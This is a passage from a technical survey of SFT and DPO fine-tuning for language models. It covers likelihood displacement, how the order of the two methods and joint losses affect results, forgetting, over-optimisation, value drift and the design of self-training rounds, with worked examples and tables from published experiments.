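Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, then running DPO as usual. The SFT stage makes the rejected responses more likely, so DPO starts by pushing down outputs that are not already very unlikely. This means training the model on answers that DPO will then teach it to avoid, but in many chat datasets the rejected responses are also reasonable answers.

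They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B, with two epochs of SFT and then DPO with identical settings for both versions. Two language models judged the two versions' answers to 1,000 test questions. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model trained on both kinds of response.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
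| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model with the extra SFT data was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, although the judges disagreed about how much better. Other responses also lost probability more slowly.

The extra SFT did less for chosen responses in Mouiche and Bahi's experiments. On Pythia-410M, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 12.2 with the extra SFT and 11.9 without it. For unrelated responses, it fell by 20.3 with the extra SFT and 27.6 without it. The extra SFT therefore seems to have reduced the squeeze on the rest of the distribution without reducing the fall for chosen responses.

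For self-training on reasoning problems, the remedy would mean running SFT on wrong answers. It may be less necessary there, because the rejected responses are the model's own samples and usually start out fairly likely.

### Why on-policy pairs weaken the squeeze

In the last row of the egg table, pushing down the most likely answer raises the probability of all the others, including the correct one. On-policy pairs tend to resemble this case, since a model mostly samples responses it gives a relatively high probability. An off-policy rejected response is more likely to resemble 41.

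Ren and Sutherland demonstrated the contrast in a classifier with 50 classes. When they pushed down the most likely class, the probability it lost went mainly to three other likely classes, and the rest hardly changed. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about $10^{-5}$, even fairly likely classes lost much of their probability to the most likely one. They suggest this difference is one reason on-policy DPO often works better than off-policy DPO. They didn't track the effect in on-policy training of language models, because the responses change from one generation to the next.

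If the account is right, the protection should also wear off within a round. A rejected response may be common when the model writes it, but each DPO pass makes it rarer, so a long enough round will end up lowering the probability of responses that the model already almost never produces. Shorter rounds with new samples should therefore cause less squeezing. Ren and Sutherland also warn that squeezing strengthens whatever the model already favoured, and that repeated self-training could make the consequences more serious. They don't test either prediction over several rounds.

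### When the chosen and rejected responses are too alike

The squeezing effect can't explain every fall in the chosen response's probability. Razin and colleagues found that the chosen response often becomes less likely even when each response is a single token. In that case, the upward and downward pushes act on the same choice and should cancel for every other token, making the chosen token more likely.

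Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was one word. After brief SFT on the chosen word, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. With "Yes" chosen over "No", the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Variants such as "yes" became more likely, so the meaning of the answer did not change. With "No" chosen over "Never", the probability of "No" in the small model OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most. The chosen word also became less likely in models that had not been through SFT.

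Razin and colleagues explain this by looking at how a model computes logits. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar vectors, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and a token with a quite different meaning may have a larger inner product with the remainder than the chosen token does.

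As an invented example, suppose each token vector has two coordinates, the first measuring how affirmative the token is and the second how plain it is. If "No" is $(-2, 1)$ and "Never" is $(-3, 0)$, subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(1, 1)$, so "No" is more affirmative and plainer. If the hidden vector starts at $(-1, 3)$ and we hold the token vectors fixed, one step of size 1 adds this difference and moves it to $(0, 4)$.

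| | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| Logit before | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Probability before | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 |
| Logit after | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability after | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |

The gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" has doubled from 2 to 4, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "No" has lost almost half its probability, and "Yes" has gone from very unlikely to as likely as "No".

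For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets mean the inner product. The score is high when the two sums point the same way and the rejected one is large. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as if training could adjust them directly, and it replaces a set of coefficients, which were mostly positive in practice, with 1. It is an approximation, so its value depends on how well it predicts.

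To check this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took a group of 512 from each of five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. In all three models they tried, the probability of chosen responses fell more in the groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

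Similar wording was therefore not the problem in itself, so a correct and an incorrect solution that share a long beginning don't necessarily make a bad pair. The score depends on how the model represents the responses and on their length. The hidden vectors of different responses usually have positive inner products, so a long rejected response tends to raise the score.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

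Likelihood displacement was harmful when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both had the same label. The models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

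After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both models also refused less often on requests outside the training set. Nothing in the training encouraged them to comply, but learning to prefer one refusal to another moved probability from refusals to harmful answers.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the rates dropped again when more were kept. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

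The pairs in this experiment were on-policy, so sampling from the current model is not enough to prevent displacement. Training on a comparison dataset of other models' responses, labelled by people, caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. On-policy data should help according to the squeezing account, because the rejected responses are likely under the model, but according to Razin and colleagues' account the two responses in a pair should differ clearly, and a model's own samples can be too similar.

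In self-training, the choice of judge affects how often DPO makes the preferred answer less likely. With an answer key, every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. With a reward model, there is always a highest-scoring and a lowest-scoring sample to pair, even if all the samples are nearly equivalent. Pairs of nearly equivalent samples would presumably become more common from round to round as training makes the model's samples more uniform, although Razin and colleagues ran only one round.

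### The argument that some fall is normal

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the probability of chosen responses should fall under the usual recipe. They start from an identity that follows from the definition of KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

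The left side is the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model. This average starts at zero, when the policy and the reference are the same, and becomes negative once they differ, because the KL divergence between different distributions is always positive. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51.

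The better answer rose in the example, so this alone doesn't mean that chosen responses must fall. But developers commonly make the reference model by running SFT on the chosen responses. Samples from the reference then resemble those responses, so the average for the chosen responses must fall too. In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-2.8B, the implicit rewards of chosen summaries declined when SFT came first. Without SFT, they showed little trend and stayed above zero.

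The argument depends on how closely the reference model matches the chosen responses. In self-training with an answer key, the match is usually poor because the chosen responses are only the correct part of the reference model's samples. The average log-probability over all samples must still fall, but correct answers can become more likely while wrong ones become less likely, so a fall in the probability of correct answers is harder to dismiss as normal. The argument would apply again if developers ran an SFT round on accepted responses and then used the same responses as the chosen ones in a DPO round.

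### When the fall does harm

A fall in the probability of one exact text can mean very little. A drop of 11.9 in log-probability makes a 200-token response about 150,000 times less likely, but lowers the probability of each token by an average of only 6%. Most questions put to a chat model have a huge number of acceptable answers, and the lost probability can go to other good ones. Razin and colleagues think this often happens in general instruction-following, because DPO does improve models there. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, and worsened only later.

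The danger is greater when some responses close to the chosen one have the opposite meaning, as with refusals, or when the model's most likely answer is wrong, as in the egg example. Developers can't tell these cases from harmless ones by looking at the log-probability of the chosen responses. On problems with an answer key, the relevant quantity is the total probability of all correct answers, which developers can estimate by sampling new responses and marking them.

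The size of the fall also varies greatly between models. In Mouiche and Bahi's tests on Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. On UltraFeedback, DPO made chosen responses slightly more likely in LLaMA-7B. The size of the fall in Pythia-410M is uncertain because the paper reports 11.9 in one place and 4.84 in another for what seems to be the same DPO baseline.

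Researchers still treat displacement as unsolved. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the problem critical. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also pushes down bad responses, and finds a related effect called lazy likelihood displacement. But even Mouiche and Bahi's 2026 tests used models released in 2023 and early 2024, so they don't show how large the fall is in current models.

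## Combining SFT and DPO: order, forgetting and a joint loss

Developers who use both methods usually run SFT first and DPO second. They can also reverse the order, alternate between the two, or add the two losses together. In most experiments on these choices, models were trained once on fixed datasets. These experiments show how the two methods affect each other, but not what happens when a model's own outputs are used to train it in the next round.

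### Why SFT usually comes first

DPO works best on a model that already writes reasonable answers. Suppose the chosen response is a worked solution from another source, and the base model gives it a log-probability of −300. If DPO raises that by 10 and lowers the log-probability of the rejected response by 20, then with beta at 0.1 the margin is 3 and the weight on the pair drops to about 0.05. The updates are now very small, but the solution is still so unlikely that the model will never write it. SFT on the same solution would keep raising its log-probability until each token was likely. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes cases in which SFT introduces solution structures that the model would not otherwise reliably produce.

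In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) asked how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and DPO. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths. They tested budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, with five splits between all SFT and all DPO.

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more data, a larger share of preference pairs gave better results. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. These comparisons assume that a pair and an SFT example cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated maths data with GPT-4o, a pair cost $0.0011 and an SFT example $0.0023, so a budget in dollars would favour pairs even more.

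Leaving out SFT gave worse results, especially in maths. The base model often answered a maths problem with a single word or phrase, even when told to reason step by step. DPO on 10,000 examples produced some more reasoning but did not teach the required format or improve accuracy much. Moving less than 10% of the budget to an initial SFT stage fixed this and improved results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 15–20%. Lowering beta also helped slightly, as one would expect if DPO was stopping before the worked solutions became likely.

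In self-training, the same samples can supply both SFT examples and DPO preference pairs, so there is no annotation budget to divide between the two methods. The cold-start problem is also different, because a model that never reasons step by step can't generate step-by-step examples for either method. It may need a few outside demonstrations before the first round.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found almost no cold-start problem when DPO started without SFT. They trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.9% with SFT only, 89.5% with DPO only, 89.8% with three epochs of SFT before DPO, and 90.1% with nine. They ran each version once, so the differences could be due to chance.

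The near-tie arises because the task has only two possible answers, and each pair sets the correct label against the wrong one. If $z$ is the gap between the two logits, the SFT loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$. Feng and Yang write their DPO loss without a reference model, which makes it $-\log \sigma(\beta z)$, so the two losses differ only in how they scale $z$. This equivalence disappears with longer responses, because probability can go to a huge number of texts outside the pair.

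### A lower learning rate for SFT

An SFT stage can also move the model too far from the base model. Wang and colleagues had argued that nothing in the SFT loss restrains this movement, and they tested a lower learning rate as a remedy. They reduced it from the usual $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B, then ran DPO with unchanged settings. The AlpacaEval 2 figures here are win rates adjusted for answer length.

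| Model and SFT learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | Arena-Hard after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, usual | 5.8% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, lower | 6.3% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B, usual | 5.7% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B, lower | 6.7% | 21.5% | 21.6% |

The lower learning rate improved the SFT models by at most one point on AlpacaEval 2, but it improved the models after DPO by 2 to 6 points. The modified SFT losses that Wang and colleagues derived gave further gains when used with this learning rate.

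Other differences in training may have contributed to this result, because the models with the usual rate were public checkpoints from another group. The benefit of the lower rate also depended on the training that followed. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, the lower rate raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.5% to 28.5% but cut Mistral's Arena-Hard score from 22.6% to 14.9%.

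Wang and colleagues also stopped SFT at various points and ran DPO from each. Scores after DPO rose quickly with the first SFT steps and then levelled off. They conclude that most of the preparation for DPO was complete by step 150, after about 19,000 of the dataset's 200,000 examples (128 per step). This fits Ren and Sutherland's observation that DPO lowers the probability of the tracked responses faster after a long SFT stage than after a short one. Both results favour a brief or gentle SFT stage, at least when the preference pairs come from a fixed dataset.

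### When the second stage undoes the first

Each stage trains on its own loss, and nothing in that loss preserves what the other stage achieved. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied this problem with separate datasets for the two stages. They judge a model by a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

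where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of DPO. Their theorem concerns a model that goes through DPO and then SFT, for the same number of steps. It states that there are datasets for which the final model's weighted loss stays above the best possible value by at least a fixed amount, for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1 and however long both stages last.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The SFT data contain A and B equally often, while the preference data always prefer A. With beta at 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the weighted loss reaches its minimum of 0.56 when A has a probability of 0.75. But a long SFT stage after DPO will bring A back to 0.5, where the weighted loss is 0.69, regardless of how far DPO had moved it. Training longer in both stages doesn't close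 this gap of 0.13.

If the SFT data had contained only A, both losses would have pushed in the same direction and left no gap. The theorem proves that some pairs of datasets have a lasting gap, not that all do. It also assumes a simplified model with fixed features, where training adjusts only a final layer. Self-training with an answer key is closer to the harmless case, because the accepted answers in the SFT data are also the chosen answers in the pairs. The two losses can still push towards different divisions of probability among correct answers.

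Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, make a more general claim: whichever of the two comes second damages what the first achieved. Their proof for SFT followed by reinforcement learning supposes that SFT has matched its data perfectly and that reinforcement learning then reaches the best policy under a KL penalty. The SFT loss must then rise by

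$$\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

averaged over prompts, where the expectation is over the SFT data. This amount is never negative. In the earlier example with beta at 0.5, the best policy moved an even split between two answers to 88% and 12%. If the even split came from the SFT data, the SFT loss rises from 0.69 to 1.13.

This part of the proof carries over to DPO in an idealised form, because DPO's derivation starts from the same best policy. In practice, DPO trains on a limited set of pairs and may never reach that policy. With any method, though, a model that matches its SFT data perfectly has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change to its probabilities on those prompts raises the loss. The loss can rise even when the answers improve, as in the example, where the model now gives the better answer more often.

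The proof for the opposite order needs a stronger assumption, that moving away from the model produced by reinforcement learning always lowers the reward. This can be false when the first stage had a KL penalty. In the example, SFT on the better answer would move the model from 88% towards 100% and so raise the reward. An SFT round on accepted answers has much the same effect, so this half of the proof does not show that an SFT round must undo a DPO round.

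Niu and colleagues tested both orders by training Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using GRPO rather than DPO for the reinforcement learning stage. When SFT came first, the SFT loss climbed as soon as reinforcement learning began and ended above the base model's. When SFT came second, accuracy fell to 67%, slightly below the base model's 69%. The SFT data contained the correct labels, so SFT and the reward favoured the same answers. A conflict between the objectives doesn't obviously explain the fall in accuracy.

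### Forgetting between DPO stages

Forgetting can also happen when both stages use DPO. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, using the model from the first stage as the reference for the second. They tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. The table shows accuracy on the objective trained first, measured as the share of held-out preference pairs for which training had widened the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, compared with the original model. An accuracy of 50% is neutral.

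| Dataset | First objective, then second | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
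| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | instruction following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, then instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

On UltraFeedback, where the two objectives were instruction following and honesty, the second stage improved the first objective. These objectives overlap heavily, since training on instruction following alone had already brought honesty to 84.3%. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and training on either one first pushed the other below 50%. The strength of the training signal also mattered. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness survived later training on helpfulness better than helpfulness survived later training on harmlessness.

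The averages hide variation between pairs. When harmlessness followed helpfulness in HH-RLHF, 39% of the helpfulness pairs still improved, and the largest losses came in pairs that the model had separated most clearly after the first stage. Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives and found them almost perpendicular in every setting, so the second stage was not directly reversing the first. They suggest that drift or the absence of the earlier data is a more likely cause of the losses, but they measured the gradients only on the small set of added weights they trained.

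Repeated DPO rounds also reset the reference model each time, but they usually keep the same objective. By analogy with UltraFeedback, later rounds should reinforce earlier ones if the judge and the mix of problems stay the same. A schedule that trained on maths in one round and safety in the next would be more like the cases where forgetting occurred.

### Switching between the two losses

Fernando and colleagues propose choosing between DPO and SFT at every training step, so that neither runs long enough to erase the other's effect. At each update, one version, ALRIGHT, takes a DPO step on a preference pair with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise takes an SFT step on a demonstration. On average, this follows the gradient of the weighted sum of the two losses. In the same simplified model as before, they prove that the gap to the lowest weighted loss shrinks at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$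 after $T$ steps.

A second version, MAXRIGHT, replaces the random choice with a comparison of the two losses. It calculates how far each loss is from the best value it could reach alone, multiplies these distances by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and takes a step on the loss with the larger result. This requires estimating both best values in advance. Computing both losses at every step is slow, so a faster variant computes both only occasionally and uses stored values in between.

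Using Llama-3-8B, they compared these methods with sequential training and with training on a direct sum of the two losses. The preference data came from HH-RLHF and the demonstrations from GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo judged the models' answers against responses from the preference dataset. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Win rate, $\lambda$ = 0.25 | Win rate, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | Win rate, $\lambda$ = 0.75 | MMLU, range |
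|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 72.7–73.2% |
| Direct sum | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 72.3–73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 72.7–75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4–74.2% |

For the sequential models, the columns correspond to a quarter, a half and three quarters of the training spent on DPO. Both switching methods raised the win rate by at least 20 points over sequential training. The differences on MMLU were small, and the sequential model was slightly ahead in two of the six comparisons. The direct sum did about as well as switching but took up to 58% longer than sequential training.

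Switching in large blocks went much worse for Wang and colleagues, who split their SFT data and their preference data into four parts each and trained on them in turn. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after each stage.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| After DPO | 8.1% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 5.0% |

Every SFT stage after the first brought the score back to about 5%. Some effect of the earlier DPO stages may still have lasted, because the second and third DPO stages raised the score more than the first did. The fourth didn't raise it, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

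This schedule resembles alternating SFT and DPO rounds in self-training, but its data were fixed and came from other models. The SFT stages kept pulling the model back to the style of the same demonstrations. In alternating self-training rounds, the SFT data would be the current model's accepted answers, which would already reflect what it had learned from DPO.

### Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss

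The joint loss trains on one preference pair at a time and uses the chosen response twice, once in the comparison and once as an SFT target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ weights the SFT term, and $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. Some implementations don't divide by length. Unlike Fernando and colleagues' direct sum, this loss needs no separate set of demonstrations.

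Let $s$ be the weight in the DPO gradient. Training on the joint loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up with strength $\beta s + \alpha/|y_w|$ and that of the rejected response down with strength $\beta s$. In ordinary DPO the two strengths are equal. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and a chosen response of 200 tokens, the joint loss's two strengths change as follows while the model learns the pair.

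| Weight $s$ | Push up on chosen | Push down on rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 0.007 | 0.0057 | 0.0007 | 8 |

The SFT term hardly matters at first, but it gains influence as the margin grows, because the DPO gradient shrinks and the SFT gradient does not. By that stage the rejected response is often already improbable, and lowering its probability further causes the squeezing effect described earlier. Without the division by length, the ratio would be 21 from the start, and training would be mostly SFT with a small contrastive correction. The same $\alpha$ can therefore weight SFT very differently depending on whether an implementation divides by length.

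The SFT term also makes the loss depend on how likely the chosen response is, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. If two updates produce the same margin, the joint loss is lower for the one that leaves the chosen response more likely. The SFT term penalises any fall in the chosen response's likelihood, but it doesn't guarantee a rise, since a strong enough effect from the rejected response can outweigh it.

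Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term to the DPO loss prevented the drop in refusals that plain DPO caused, and Pang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy in repeated training on reasoning problems. Wang and colleagues also combined the two losses, training on UltraFeedback, but every setting they tried scored poorly. They adjusted the weight on the DPO loss during the run, halving or doubling it according to how accurately the model ranked the pairs. They suspect that SFT would do better in tasks where the demonstrations are closer to optimal. Maths solutions that have passed a check against an answer key fit that description fairly well.

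The SFT term's push on chosen responses doesn't fade, which can be a drawback. Beta limits how far DPO moves the model from the reference, but it doesn't limit the SFT term. The experiments that split the DPO gradient also suggest that a push on chosen responses can hinder training late in a long run, although short rounds may end before that happens.

### Why the SFT term might prevent over-optimisation

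*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the SFT term. Preference data never cover every response, so many reward functions fit the recorded pairs about equally well. Some of these functions give a high reward to responses that appear in none of the pairs. A policy trained to maximise such a reward will move towards those responses, and its apparent reward will rise without any improvement in quality.

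The proposed remedy is to choose the policy that does best when an adversary picks the reward. The adversary wants the policy to look bad next to a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, but pays a price for contradicting the data:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \;\; \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}(r)$$

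The last term is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward $r$ on the recorded pairs, and $\eta$ sets the adversary's influence. In the egg problem, suppose the data contain many comparisons of 43 with 48 but none involving 28. The adversary has to give 43 a higher reward than 48, but it can give 28 a very low reward without increasing this loss, so a cautious policy gains nothing by moving towards 28.

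A few steps turn this into a practical loss.

1. Under suitable conditions, the maximum and the minimum can change places. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the one from the derivation of DPO, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta \log Z(x)$.
2. The same derivation expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this for the baseline's reward makes the two $\log Z(x)$ terms cancel.
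3. The part in large brackets becomes the average of $-\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the baseline's responses, and the loss on the pairs becomes the DPO loss.

Up to a constant, what remains is

$$\min_\pi \;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. If the chosen responses are the baseline, the full objective is the joint loss without the division by length, with $\alpha$ equal to $\eta\beta$. A larger weight on the SFT term therefore corresponds to a stronger adversary and a more cautious policy.

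The argument addresses errors caused by missing data, but it doesn't help against a judge that is consistently wrong in the same way. If a reward model always prefers the longer answer, the pairs will consistently show this preference, and the adversary is penalised for contradicting it. The chosen responses will also be the longer ones, so the SFT term will reinforce the bias. When responses are judged against an answer key, the same applies to faulty working that reaches the right answer.

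### What each stage does to a model's values

The opinions a model expresses, like its accuracy and win rate, can survive a later training stage or disappear in it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these opinions through SFT and then preference training. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

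SFT changed the answers quickly, and the direction of the change depended on the training data. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

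DPO on UltraFeedback had smaller effects. On abortion, immigration and climate change, no share moved by more than 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the chosen and rejected responses in standard preference datasets, which express nearly the same values and so provide little information about them. When they used synthetic pairs whose responses differed in values, preference training changed the models' stances, and the outcome varied with the algorithm. Standard preference data can also have a larger effect, as SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points.

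Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built training sets from survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both in either order. On the topics in the training data, all five sequences made the models more one-sided than the data. The effect was weaker in sequences that ended with GRPO than in those that ended with DPO or used SFT alone.

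The DPO loss is one cause of this exaggeration. If 70% of pairs prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85. With beta at 0.1, reaching that margin means raising the odds of A against B by a factor of about 4,800, so a model that started out undecided would almost always answer A. The DPO loss can't be the whole explanation, because SFT alone also exaggerated the majority view, even though its loss is lowest when the model copies the 70:30 split.

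Liu and colleagues then tried to remove an opinion a model had already learned. They started from 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which ranged from siding entirely with Republicans to siding almost entirely with Democrats. A second SFT stage on roughly balanced data made them all neutral. DPO on balanced data changed them little, and the most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become neutral.

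This difference follows from the two losses. SFT pulls the model towards the proportions in its data from any starting point. When half of the pairs prefer each answer, the best margin for DPO is zero, and the reference model already has that margin. DPO therefore moves the model away from its starting point only as far as the preference pairs require, while SFT tends to overwrite that starting point. In alternating rounds, an SFT round would be more likely to reset how often the model gives each kind of answer, and a DPO round would be more likely to adjust the existing frequencies. Neither study ran repeated rounds, so this is a prediction.

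### DPO first, then SFT on the model's own reflections

Running DPO before SFT can make sense when the DPO-trained model generates the SFT data. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes such a recipe for giving an assistant a particular personality, starting from a written list of character traits called a constitution.

The DPO stage uses a mix of general prompts and prompts related to the constitution. The chosen responses come from a stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which has the traits in its instructions. The rejected responses come from the model in training, which answers without the traits. The training data leave out the instructions and the stronger model's reasoning, so the model in training has to learn to show the character without those instructions. The DPO loss also has an SFT term and an explicit KL penalty, both computed per token. Each combination of model and personality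 uses about 6 million tokens of training data.

After DPO, the model writes reflections on its own character and holds conversations with a copy of itself. The last stage is SFT on these texts. The order matters because a model that had not yet learned the character would have little to write about it.

Forgetting is also less likely here than in Fernando and colleagues' experiments because the model writes its own SFT data, whereas their demonstrations came from GPT-4. If a model trains by SFT on its own unfiltered answers to the same prompts, the average first update is zero, because the data already match its probabilities. Any systematic change must come from a difference between how the texts were produced and how they are used in training. In the character recipe, the model writes with extra instructions that the training data omit. In an SFT round, the difference is the filter, which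 removes wrong answers but largely preserves the model's other habits, including those it learned from DPO.

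## How a round is built, and what repetition does in theory

Self-training methods that use the same loss can still differ in most other ways. Developers have to decide what judges the responses, whether to reuse the same prompts, which model to start training from and how much old data to keep. For DPO they also have to choose a reference model for each round.

### The choices behind a round

STaR and Self-Rewarding Language Models are two of the early loops from the background section. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which contrasts answers from an existing dataset with the model's own. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* presents DICE, which uses DPO's implicit reward as the judge.

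| Method | Training step | Judge | Prompts | Each round starts from | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | SFT | answer key | fixed | the original model | none |
| Self-Rewarding | DPO | the model itself, giving scores | new | the previous round's model | none |
| SPIN | DPO-style loss | none, dataset answers always win | fixed | the previous round's model | last round's samples |
| DICE | DPO | the model's implicit reward | fixed | the previous round's model | some of the original preference pairs |

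In Self-Rewarding, the model follows a written instruction to give each response up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores per response because the scores varied. They had used SFT on 1,630 example evaluations to teach the model to judge responses. Because the model being trained is also the judge, its standards can change from round to round.

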